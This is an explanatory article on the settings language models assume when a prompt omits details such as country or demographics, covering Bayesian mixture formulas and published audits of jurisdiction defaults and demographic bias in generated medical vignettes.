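# What Language Models Assume When a Prompt Leaves the Setting Unstated

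## How a model fills in what the prompt leaves out

A large language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most of its knowledge comes from pretraining, in which a developer trains it to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes in its developer glossary that a model fresh from pretraining is not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. A prompt is the text a model is given to continue. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In a process called sampling, the software around the model draws one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A number called the temperature controls the draw. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and close to 0 it nearly always takes the most probable token.

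The models most people use have also gone through post-training, the tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This tuning changes which outputs a model is likely to produce, so *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs*, an explainer from Georgetown University's CSET, calls next-word prediction an incomplete description of most models in use. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On that view, an assistant still draws on what pretraining taught it about people, places and ways of writing.

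A language model constantly has to fill in details because prompts leave so much out. Suppose an employee of an international company asks the company's chatbot how many weeks of paid leave its benefits include after a birth. The answer depends on the country where the employee works. The question does not name one, but the chatbot still replies with a number.

The setting, written c, is the facts on which the right answer depends, whether or not the prompt states them. Here c is a country; elsewhere it may be a date, a user's age, the way a researcher ran an experiment, or several such facts at once. The query, q, is the text the model receives. A prompt is underspecified if it is compatible with several settings that call for different answers. The chatbot's number is right for some country and wrong for others, and that country is the model's default assumption. The word "assumption" describes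 only the answer and does not imply that the model went through a list of countries and chose one.

The setting a model assumes may vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. The assumed distribution, P(c|q), is the probability that the model's behaviour implicitly gives to each possible setting c, given the query q. The target distribution, π(c), describes the actual settings among the users, or in the experiment, that the answer is for. Most problems with underspecified prompts come from the difference between these two distributions.

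### The answer as a mixture

Suppose that the possible settings do not overlap and cover every case. The probability of an answer y is then the sum, over all settings, of the probability of getting y together with that setting, and the product rule splits each term in two:

P(y|q) = Σ P(y, c|q) = Σ P(y|q, c) P(c|q)

P(y|q, c) is the probability of the answer once the country is fixed, and P(c|q) is the weight the model gives that country when the query doesn't name one. A model can give the correct leave rules for every country when the country is specified and still mislead most of the people who don't specify one, because it weights the countries wrongly.

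Bayes' rule opens up the weights:

P(c|q) = P(q|c) P(c) / P(q) ∝ P(q|c) P(c)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; P(q) is the same for every country and only makes the weights add up to one. P(c) is the prior, the weight of a setting before the query is considered. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) illustrates the prior with a model that must guess how long a man will live from a description of his current state. The guess may rest on both the description and background knowledge of how long people usually live. P(q|c) is the likelihood, the probability that someone in setting c would produce exactly this query. A pretrained model learns both factors from its training text, the prior from how much of the text concerns each setting and the likelihood from how people in each setting write.

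With invented figures for the leave question, the calculation runs as follows.

| Country | Share of training text | Uses of the query's wording per million documents | Assumed distribution | Actual users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.60 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| United Kingdom | 0.20 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| India | 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Multiplying share by rate gives 3.0, 0.6 and 0.4, and dividing each by their total of 4.0 gives the assumed distribution. Suppose the employee now uses a phrase that is common in British and Indian writing but rare in American writing, so that the rates become 1, 10 and 8. The weights move to about 0.14, 0.48 and 0.38, although the employee still hasn't named a country. This sensitivity to wording often helps, but Gui and Toubia (2025) found in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that it also lets a changed price in a simulated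 shopping experiment shift other facts that should have stayed fixed.

Words themselves can have a default reading. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, give the example of a user who writes "please revert with the numbers" without stating that their dialect is Indian English, where "revert" means "reply". The model's coding data mostly pairs "revert" with "undo".

### What the wrong weights cost

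When the answer is a number Y, the model's average answer over many samples is Σ P(c|q) E[Y|q, c], where E[Y|q, c] is the average answer within one setting. The users' own mix of countries calls for an average of Σ π(c) E[Y|q, c]. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the bias:

bias = Σ [P(c|q) − π(c)] E[Y|q, c]

If the company grants 10 weeks in the United States, 40 in the United Kingdom and 30 in India, the model's answers average 16.5 weeks while the users' true entitlement averages 24, a bias of −7.5 weeks. India has the largest effect, −9 weeks, because the model gives it 30 percentage points too little weight. The surplus of American answers adds 3.5 weeks, and the small shortfall of British answers subtracts 2.

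The bias is zero if the assumed and target distributions agree, since every bracket is then zero. It is also zero if the setting does not affect the answer. If the entitlement were 30 weeks in every country, the formula would reduce to 30 times the sum of the brackets, which is always zero because both distributions sum to one. Errors can also cancel by chance. With the same wrong weights, entitlements of 20, 50 and 15 weeks would give a bias of exactly zero, so an accurate average is poor evidence that a model assumes the right settings. The formula covers only the error from assuming the wrong settings. If the model also gets some country's rules wrong, that error, averaged over the users' actual countries, is added to the bias.

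An employee wants the rule for one country, so an unbiased average is of little use to them. If the model samples a country from its assumed distribution, the country matches the user's with probability 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.37. If it always answers for the United States, it matches 40% of users, three percentage points more. But always answering "10 weeks" puts the average 14 weeks below the truth, nearly double the earlier bias. Lowering the temperature pushes a model from sampling towards always giving the same answer. If a single token determined the country, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the American share from 0.75 to about 0.95.

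Correcting the weights has the opposite effect. A model that sampled countries in exactly the users' proportions would have no bias, but its answers would fit only 36% of users. That suits someone who runs a simulation and needs the right average. Someone who runs a help desk should prefer a model that always assumes the largest group's country, because its answers would fit 40% of users. No choice of weights can do better as long as each reply covers one country and the query carries no further clue. Gui and Toubia point out that if two questions with different correct answers reach the model as the same prompt, a model that answers one correctly must, as a matter of logic, get the other wrong, however advanced it is.

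### The model as an implicit Bayesian

This view of language models comes from an explanation of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt without changing the model's parameters. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) begin with a prompt stating that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, which breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", though nothing in the prompt names nationality as the task. They explain this by the coherence of real documents. To predict the next sentence of a short biography, a model must infer that the text is a biography, and they argue that the same kind of inference applies to a list of examples. Their central equation is the mixture formula, with a hidden "concept" in place of the country in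 the leave question. The probability of an output is its average probability across concepts, with each concept weighted by its probability given the prompt.

They prove that this inference finds the right concept under three strong assumptions: pretraining documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple statistical models of text driven by an unseen state), the language model fits that mixture exactly, and the concept behind the prompt occurs in the mixture. The weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is then exp(n·r), where n is the number of examples and r measures how much better or worse the wrong concept explains them on average. If the concepts are distinct enough, r settles at a negative value as n grows, and the relative weight of each wrong concept shrinks exponentially. An underspecified question usually comes with no examples to rule out the wrong settings,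 so the setting the model assumes depends on the prior and the wording of the query.

Examples do not help much either if they fit several settings. Tong and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B-A22B, a Chinese open-weight model, eight examples from a task that matches countries to sports. Accuracy was about 60% when the examples used distinctive national sports, which identified the rule, and about 20% when several rules could explain the sports.

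Pretraining should push a model in this direction. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) considers a model that learns from many sequences, each from a source with freshly drawn parameters, so the model cannot memorise the parameters of the next source. The predictor with the lowest expected training loss starts from the true distribution of the parameters, updates it by Bayes' rule after each token and averages its forecasts accordingly. Feder and Urbanke compared this ideal with small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained one network on coins that came up heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins of every possible bias. On the same test sequences of 20% and 80% coins, having the right prior made the first network's total loss over 256 predictions 2.293 bits lower than the second's, compared with 2.290 bits in the ideal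 case.

Their most relevant test here gives the transformer a wrong assumption that it cannot correct. They trained it on sequences in which a fixed table matched each token to a pair of symbols, then shuffled the matches without signalling the change. An ideal Bayesian predictor that knows only the training family would keep using the old table, and in theory should lose 2.237 bits per prediction however long the sequence gets. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer was losing 2.309 bits per prediction.

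The researchers built the source in these experiments, so they knew the correct posterior, meaning the correct weights after seeing the data. Nobody knows the correct posterior for ordinary language. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), which also uses an artificial setting, objects to earlier work because without a known posterior, one cannot tell Bayesian computation from learned rules of thumb or memorised templates.

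General-purpose models have a more mixed record. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the martingale property, which any Bayesian's forecasts must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. Someone who has seen 50 coin tosses and then imagines 25 more should, on average over the imagined tosses, keep the same forecast, because imagining supplies no evidence. Llama-2, Mistral and several GPT models mostly satisfied the property when they generated 25 further tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but violated it more often over 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly even on short runs. Falck and colleagues concluded that their results falsify the Bayesian hypothesis. However, the tasks were small and synthetic, and the researchers suggest that post-training may explain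 why GPT-3.5 did worse on the coins than the larger GPT-3. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cautions that sampled outputs make it hard to separate a model's beliefs from random variation in sampling, and works directly with the model's probabilities.

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that models often started from a biased prior and then broadly followed Bayesian updating as they saw more coin flips. Most of the deviation came from the prior rather than the updating. If that holds more widely, underspecified prompts are the worst case, because they leave a model close to its prior.

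In the newest of these tests, accuracy depended on whether models could reason before answering. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) described an invented world of eight protein classes to several models, gave them an explicit prior and the full probabilities of every experimental result, and asked them to update their probabilities as results came in. Models that had to answer at once deviated far from Bayes' rule after a few experiments. Recent models came close to the exact answer when they could write out their reasoning first, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a tool for running code, approximated posteriors that have no exact formula. But an underspecified prompt doesn't supply the prior and likelihoods as these prompts did, so a model that calculates correctly can still make a poor assumption if it starts from a poor prior.

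Filbry and colleagues also found that models often gave contradictory probabilities for related events when asked about them in separate chats. For almost every combination of model and rule of probability, the model broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell to 10% when the questions were asked within a single chat. Applying a model's assumed distribution for one query to a reworded version is therefore risky, because the two answers may not reflect a single stable prior.

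The mixture formula follows from the rules of probability for any model whose answers can be sorted by setting, so it does not depend on the Bayesian account. It describes the model's behaviour and does not show that the network holds a list of countries and adds up the terms. Tong and colleagues state this limit in their own theory. They write that training loss determines the ideal predictor only for the kinds of prompts that pretraining covers, and that even there it does not determine how to divide that predictor into hidden tasks. Two networks could give identical answers to the leave question but compute them differently. Any method that treats a model's answers as draws from a true posterior does depend on the Bayesian account, and Zhu and Griffiths say that they assume this in their method.

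### Useful defaults and ignored facts

Defaults are often convenient because they save users from attaching a country, a date and a biography to every question. Most of what a prompt omits doesn't affect the answer, and when it does, a setting that is common in the training text is often common among users too. Whether a learned association helps depends on the purpose. Gui and Toubia point out that an association between a product's price and its competitors' prices is useful to a researcher who wants to know what usually goes together, but harmful to one who wants to change a single price and hold the rest fixed.

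In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. They drew up 60 requirements that a developer might have for a code explainer, a travel adviser or a writer of product descriptions, and left some out of each prompt. A requirement on the output is not quite a setting, but a prompt can leave it unstated in the same way. In 41.1% of cases, the three models they tested met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, probably because models learn such habits in post-training. It fell to 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as a warning about the weather. These are the closest to the leave question, since the right output depends on the facts of the case. On average, leaving a requirement out lowered accuracy by 22.6%. The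 good defaults were also fragile, with large drops after a model update almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

A wrong answer that looks like a bad default can have another cause. If the employee writes "I work in Pune" and still gets the American figure, the model has failed to use a setting the prompt supplied. It should have considered only India, and the usual remedy of adding the country doesn't apply. Models do sometimes underuse what a prompt states. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026), every model tested made far less use of a highly specific description than an ideal Bayesian would, unless it could reason first. When an answer assumes the wrong country, it therefore helps to check whether the prompt gave the right one before blaming the default.

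## Finding what a prompt leaves open and which setting the model supplies

A default assumption is hard to see in a single answer. "You get 10 weeks of paid leave" looks equally sound to an employee in Chicago, for whom it is right, and to one in Pune, for whom it is wrong. Someone who wants to know what a model assumes can find out in five steps:

1. List the facts that would change the right answer. For the leave question these include the country, whether the employee gave birth or is the other parent, and the date of the birth if the rules have changed.
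2. Remove every clue to those facts from the question, including indirect clues such as local terms and spelling.
3. Put the question to the model many times, in several wordings, and keep all the answers.
4. Code each answer, meaning label it with the setting it presupposes. An answer of 10 weeks gets the label "United States", and a reply that asks for the country gets "none".
5. Compare the share of each label, which estimates P(c|q), with π(c), the countries where the company's employees actually work.

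Published audits tend to be strong on some of these steps and thin on others.

### Listing the missing facts

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, measured how often queries leave such facts out. They took 3,580 queries from five collections used to test language models. Most came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. The researchers developed categories by reading queries, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort the queries into them. A query could fall into several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

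| Type of query | Meaning | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Lacks information that any answer needs | "What is the best team in the league?" | 18.27% |
| Ambiguous | Has more than one interpretation | "What is a transformer?" | 1.87% |
| Subjective | Depends on opinions or values | "Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century?" | 18.69% |
| Open-ended | Allows many detailed answers | "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?" | 76.17% |
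| Closed-ended | Calls for one short, specific answer | "What is the capital of France?" | 27.46% |

An open-ended query is underspecified only if people in different circumstances need different answers, so the 76% figure overstates the problem. Closed-ended queries can also be underspecified. The leave question is closed-ended because it has a short, definite answer in every country, but it is incomplete because it doesn't name the country.

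The next stage of the work gives a more direct estimate. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each judged whether a query needed more context, and all three agreed that 1,881 queries (53%) did. The models also wrote up to ten follow-up questions per query, each with a list of plausible replies. For a query about how long a child will take to speak with therapy, the questions covered the child's age, the diagnosis and the frequency of sessions. The instructions required that different replies to a question call for different responses to the original query, which is nearly the definition of an underspecified prompt. Malaviya and colleagues kept only the questions that all three models considered important.

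Next, 251 people checked the results for 154 queries, with three people per query. The majority judged about 76% of the follow-up questions important. They found about 90% of the lists of replies realistic, 80% diverse and 75% complete. Models can therefore draft a useful list of missing facts, but some of their questions are unnecessary and some of the lists lack a plausible reply.

A bigger gap in the check, for an audit, is that people rated only the questions they saw, so the figures don't show how many important questions the models missed. A model that assumes the setting is the United States might not produce a question about the country. It is safer to have someone who knows the subject extend the list, or to work through a fixed set of attributes. Malaviya and colleagues used twelve in a later test: level of detail, expertise, length, format, style, audience, region, culture, age,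 economic situation, politics and gender. The twelve don't include dates, although tax rates and laws change from year to year.

Missing context can also change how answers are graded. Malaviya and colleagues had five models judge pairs of answers that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash had written without any context. When the judges saw only the query, the majority preferred Gemini's answer for 53% of queries and GPT-4o's for 39%. When they also saw an invented context for the user, the ranking reversed, with GPT-4o preferred by 54% to 46%. Human judges changed little, preferring Gemini by 49% to 40% without the context and by 51% to 41% with it.

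### Whose circumstances a default answer fits

With a list of possible settings, researchers can test how well an ordinary answer would serve a user in each one. For each of the twelve attributes, Malaviya and colleagues collected up to 1,000 queries for which that attribute mattered. GPT-4o answered them without any context. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated the relevance of each answer from 1 to 5, once for every value of the attribute. When the attribute was expertise, for example, it rated the same answer for a complete beginner, an expert and three levels in between.

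The answers suited people with a basic understanding of the topic better than experts. They also suited Western cultural contexts, middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults better than other cultures, incomes and ages. Malaviya and colleagues describe this as a possible bias towards "WEIRD" contexts, psychology's abbreviation for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.

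The evidence is stronger for some of these attributes than for others. People rated answers to 25 queries for each of three attributes, and Malaviya and colleagues compared these ratings with Gemini's using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two judges put everything in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.651 for age, 0.531 for culture and 0.276 for economic situation. They write that firmer conclusions need stronger agreement between people and models. Most participants in their human studies also came from the United States and Britain, so they may not be good judges of what suits readers elsewhere.

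These ratings show which users an answer serves badly, but they don't estimate P(c|q), because one answer can suit several settings equally well. For example, an explanation of why coffee is good for you may suit healthy adults in every country but fail people with high blood pressure anywhere. Estimating the assumed distribution requires someone to decide which setting each answer presupposes.

### Removing the clues

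In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested which country's rules a chatbot applies when a question about law or public services does not name a country, and whether the language of the question makes a difference. They chose 60 topics, including income tax, pensions, data protection and paid leave, after reviewing legal datasets and international frameworks such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They removed local terminology and the names of countries, laws and agencies, and reduced each topic to a short phrase such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms". A bilingual researcher wrote matching versions in English and Chinese.

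Removing every clue about the setting is almost impossible. Two of the English prompts contain "labor", the American spelling. The Chinese prompts use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. A British or Taiwanese user would have typed something slightly different, and the example of "revert" in Indian English shows that small differences in wording can change what a model assumes. Wang and Suresh say that they cannot separate the effect of language from the effects of translated wording or of hidden instructions that a provider may add to its service.

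Removing clues can also make a prompt unlike anything a user would write. A bare phrase reads as a request for an overview of the subject, while someone with a tax problem usually gives details and wants a question answered. Wang and Suresh therefore describe their prompts as probes of the model's default, not as a representative sample of requests.

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) kept full questions, such as "When does the tax year end?" Its test set, LocQA, has 44 questions in 12 languages, with answers for 49 countries and regions. The guidelines for preparing it ruled out phrases like "your country" and required general words to be translated with general words. In Hebrew, for example, "parliament" could not become "Knesset", the name of the Israeli parliament.

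### Collecting enough answers

Wang and Suresh tested their prompts on seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones. They used three versions of the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's text. One version had no instructions, one asked for a helpful, direct and concise answer, and one told the model to give only its single best response. The combinations of 60 topics, two languages, seven models and three system prompts produced 2,520 answers.

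The audit collected only one answer for each combination, at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves little room for variation. It therefore shows how often a country is the default across 60 topics, but not how the model's answers to any one question would vary. Estimating P(c|q) for a single query requires repeated answers at the temperature users get.

Reading answers one at a time can miss assumptions that show up when the answers are counted. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four inexpensive models complete mental health questionnaires for people with 120 different demographic profiles. The prompts didn't say how severe any symptoms were. Of the simulated patients with elevated depression scores, 97.3% satisfied a formal diagnostic rule, so a clinician applying that rule case by case would have found little wrong. But 18.2% of all the simulated patients reached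 the threshold for treatment, compared with 7.5% of American adults. Every group for which Keough had national figures scored between 2.8 and 5.5 points too high on a 24-point scale. Single answers were also unstable. At the models' default settings, two answers to the same prompt put a third of the patients in different severity categories.

### Coding the assumed setting

One bilingual annotator labelled all 2,520 answers in the jurisdiction audit without knowing which model had written them. An answer counted as American, Chinese or from another single jurisdiction if it named the place or referred to its institutions. For example, mentioning the IRS, the US tax agency, was enough for an answer to count as American. The annotator labelled answers "multiple" if they compared places without choosing one, and "generic" if they stayed with general principles. Refusals and irrelevant replies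 got a separate label.

To test the coding rules, a second person relabelled 150 answers spread across every combination of model, language and system prompt. The two coders agreed on 125 (83.3%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.78, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. It was slightly lower, 0.72, for judging only whether an answer had settled on one country. This suggests that most disagreements were about whether an answer had settled on a country, and few were about which country it was.

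The table pools the results over the seven models, with 420 answers in each row.

| System prompt | Language | US | China | Other single | Multiple | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| None | Chinese | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Helpful | English | 25.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 28.1% | 45.2% |
| Helpful | Chinese | 1.4% | 45.2% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 43.6% |
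| One answer only | English | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| One answer only | Chinese | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

When the system prompt required a single answer, 74.5% of answers to English prompts assumed American rules and 53.3% of answers to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese rules. This requirement had a much larger effect in English. Under the other two system prompts, only about a quarter of English answers assumed American rules, and more than 70% either compared several countries or stayed general.

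Requiring one answer seems to have changed whether the models committed to a country more than which country they chose. Among English answers that settled on a single jurisdiction, the models chose the United States in 83% when there was no system prompt and in 82% when they had to give one answer. A model that usually hedges can therefore still have a strong default, which appears when a developer demands a single answer. The comparison is not exact, because the topics on which models commit without being required to may not be typical of all 60.

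Under all three system prompts, all seven models leaned towards the United States in English and towards China in Chinese. The developer's nationality mattered less than the language. When one answer was required, models from Chinese companies applied American rules to 81% of the English prompts, compared with 70% for models from American companies. The size of the language effect is less certain than its direction. Under the same requirement, switching from English to Chinese raised the American models' share of answers based on Chinese rules by 57.9 percentage points, but with only four such models, the 95% interval ran from 20.4 to 84.6.

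Hand coding on this scale is slow, but Wang and Suresh decided against using a faster language model because its own default country might affect its judgements. Mor-Lan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash for a narrower task. They already had the correct answer for each place, so the model only had to identify which of those answers a response contained. It agreed with human coders on 92% of 80 judgements, a small enough sample that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 97%. When they repeated the coding with GPT-5-mini, the scores for bias towards American answers correlated at 0.99 with the original ones. Switching models therefore made little difference, though both models could make the same errors.

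Coding by content can't distinguish between settings that have the same answer. The emergency number is 911 in both Mexico and the United States, so a response of "911" to a question in Spanish doesn't reveal which country the model assumed. Similarly, Indonesia shares the American drinking age of 21. Researchers can avoid the problem by using questions whose answers differ across all plausible settings. Where such questions aren't available, they have to subtract the expected number of coincidences from the total.

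### Comparing the answers with a target

The 74.5% in the jurisdiction audit is not an error rate, because the right figure depends on where a service's users live. It would be too low if all the English-speaking users lived in the United States, while nearly all of those answers would be wrong for a service used by Canadians. Wang and Suresh had no data on who asks such questions, so their audit doesn't compare the figure with π(c).

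For questions in the 11 languages other than English, Mor-Lan and colleagues calculated how often a response included the American answer and subtracted how often that answer also happened to be correct for the place in question. On average over 32 models, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses and was correct for 26% of the places, a difference of 24 percentage points.

That figure should be read with care because it counts any response that includes the American answer. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and unnecessarily added the American one. It replaced the local answer with the American one in only 6.5%. So a response that lists many countries, including the United States, scores as more biased than one that silently picks some other wrong country. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared models before and after post-training and found that the increase in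 this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the increase in the number of answers per response.

The choice of target can reverse a finding. Mor-Lan and colleagues gave every country within a language roughly equal weight, and found that the models underrepresented small countries such as Honduras and El Salvador. A country with ten times as many speakers scored only 0.19 higher on their measure of representation, where 1 means a country gets its expected share. If the target were each country's number of speakers, the largest countries would tend to be underrepresented instead. Equal weights suit a test of fairness between countries, but a company that wants to know how many users will get the wrong answer should use its own user figures.

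Health statistics provide firmer targets because they record who has each disease. The method dates from a test of GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) asked the model to write short patient descriptions (vignettes) like those medical schools use in teaching. The prompts named a disease and requested demographic details but left the patient's race and gender open. For each of 18 diseases, the researchers ran ten prompts 100 times each. The resulting 1,000 patients per disease were enough to detect a difference of about 7 percentage points from the true US figures.

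GPT-4 exaggerated real differences between groups. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common among women and among people of African ancestry. In GPT-4's vignettes, 966 of 1,000 sarcoidosis patients were Black, 835 were women and 810 were Black women. In vignettes that specified a gender, women made up 97% of rheumatoid arthritis patients and 96% of multiple sclerosis patients. For diseases that affect men and women about equally, such as COVID-19 and colon cancer, GPT-4 mostly wrote about men. Hispanic and Asian patients were generally too rare, but they were too common in cases of hepatitis B and tuberculosis.

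Zack and colleagues also found a way to identify an assumption that never appears in the answers. They added "I am a medical educator in [country]" to the prompts and compared the results with those of the original prompts. Naming the United States made little difference, but naming Canada or Norway substantially increased the number of White patients for most diseases. This suggests that GPT-4 had been assuming an American setting. The same method would work for the leave question if the answers contained only general advice. An auditor could add each country in turn and see which answer is closest to the one produced when no country is named.

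In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the vignette test on OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Both are reasoning models from early 2025, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers ran the same ten prompts 100 times per model for each of the same 18 diseases, producing 36,000 vignettes. The prompts specified a US population. For each disease, the researchers subtracted a group's published share of patients from its share in the vignettes, which is the bracket P(c|q) − π(c) in the bias formula. The table shows the median and range of these differences over the 18 diseases, in percentage points.

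| Patients | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
| White | −8.2 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +0.7) | −8.8 (−26 to +53) |
| Asian | −4.6 (−37 to 0) | −4.4 (−35 to +47) |
| Female | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |

At least one racial group was off by more than 20 points in 14 of the 18 diseases for o3-mini and 16 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with a published figure of 12 for GPT-4. For gender, the counts were 10 for o3-mini, 12 for DeepSeek-R1 and 12 for GPT-4. The median excess of Black patients in GPT-4's vignettes was 15 points, well below the figures for the newer models. The comparison is approximate because Docking and colleagues did not rerun GPT-4. Still, their prompts named the country, which should have brought the results closer to US statistics.

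A comparison like this needs a target that fits the models' users and is up to date. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, which evaluated Chinese language models on a similar task, used national figures from China. The models wrote too often about patients who were male, Han Chinese, highly educated and well paid. In one model's hypertension cases, 79.2% of the patients were men, compared with 42.4% in the national data. US figures would have been the wrong standard for those models if their users are in China. Keough's main comparison used surveys from 2005 to 2018, and depression has become more common since. Against a survey from 2021 to 2023, the models' excess shrank by about one point on the 24-point scale but remained for every group.

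### A typical case or a random draw

The models could produce these vignette results even if they had learned correctly who gets each disease. Someone who asks for a case of sarcoidosis may want a typical patient, but if a model supplies one every time, a thousand of its cases will be very unrepresentative. If 60% of the patients with some disease were women, a model that always described the typical patient would describe a woman every time, overstating women's share by 40 points. Docking and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

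Models behave this way on neutral subjects. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one example of each of 96 categories. In the median category, the most popular answer made up 58% of responses. The Sahara made up 99% of responses in its category, quartz 98% and Mount Everest 96%. These shares don't measure how common the models think each example is. Some categories had no such favourite. For example, the most popular country made up only 31% of responses.

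The gender results of Docking and colleagues fit this reading well, since both models consistently exaggerated the share of whichever gender was more common among the patients. The race results do not fit if "typical" means "most common". Most Americans with high blood pressure are White, because most Americans are, yet both models over-represented Black patients with that condition. Their output seems to reflect which group people most associate with the disease.

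DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning also supports this. Docking and colleagues read the intermediate steps for 20 of its vignettes and found that it justified its choices with phrases such as "more prevalent in", without citing figures. A higher rate in one group does not make that group the majority of patients. If a disease affects 2% of a group that makes up 13% of the population, and 1% of everyone else, then by Bayes' rule the group's share of the patients is 0.13 × 2 / (0.13 × 2 + 0.87 × 1), or 23%. A model that always picks the group with the higher rate has used the likelihood and ignored the prior. However, 20 vignettes is a small sample, and the reasoning a model writes out may not reflect how it reached its answer.

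Another, more mechanical explanation is that some models cannot produce random draws even when they have the right probabilities. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to choose one option with 70% probability and another with 30%. It chose the first in all 200 calls. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When asked to describe the required distribution instead, it was almost exactly right.

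Jang and colleagues' test with real opinion surveys is more informative, because describing a distribution that the prompt has just stated is little more than repetition. For 100 survey questions, they compared GPT-4o's direct estimate of how Americans had answered with the pooled answers of 100 simulated respondents. They measured error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the survey. The error was 0.22 for the direct estimate and 0.46 for the simulated respondents, which suggests that GPT-4o had information about the population that its individual answers did not reflect.

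This makes it harder to interpret the results of telling a model to follow the statistics. Zack and colleagues found that asking GPT-4 to consider how common a disease is in each group had little effect. Xing and Gouliev (2026), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, instructed five later models, among them GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to allocate patients according to the known distributions. The allocations from all five still differed significantly from those distributions for all ten diseases tested. A model that had the right figures but could not draw at random would fail in the same way, because each call produces one patient with no record of the patients in other calls. These failures therefore don't establish that the models have the wrong figures.

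An auditor can learn more by asking the model for proportions as well as cases. Suppose 60% of patients with a disease are women, but the model describes a woman every time. If it gives the correct proportion when asked, it is giving typical cases or failing to draw at random. If it gives 97%, its figures are wrong too. A teacher who needs a single example may be content with a typical patient, but someone who uses a thousand vignettes to train another medical system, a use that worries Zack and colleagues, will pass on the distortion whatever its cause.

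## Estimating the model's assumptions by repeated sampling

Repeated answers reveal a model's assumed distribution only if each one is a random draw from it. This condition can fail. GPT-4o, for example, picked a 70% option in all 200 calls. Iterated in-context learning estimates a model's prior by building each new question from the last answer. Semantic clustering groups many answers to one prompt by meaning, in the expectation that an underspecified prompt will produce several groups. Both methods depend on repeated sampling, so either can give a stable but misleading result.

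### How a chain can recover a prior

To find out what GPT-4 assumes about men's lifespans in general, whatever age the prompt gives, Zhu and Griffiths adapted a technique that psychologists use on people. It works as follows:

1. Choose a starting age for a man, up to a maximum of 150.
2. Tell the model that it is an expert at predicting future events, and ask what age a random man of that age might reach. It replies with a single number, such as 78.
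3. Draw a new age at random, with every age from 1 to 78 equally likely. It might be 31.
4. Ask the same question about a 31-year-old, and use the new prediction to draw the next age.
5. Stop after 12 rounds and keep the last prediction.

They ran 100 of these chains at temperature 1 and treated the 100 final predictions as a sample from GPT-4's prior.

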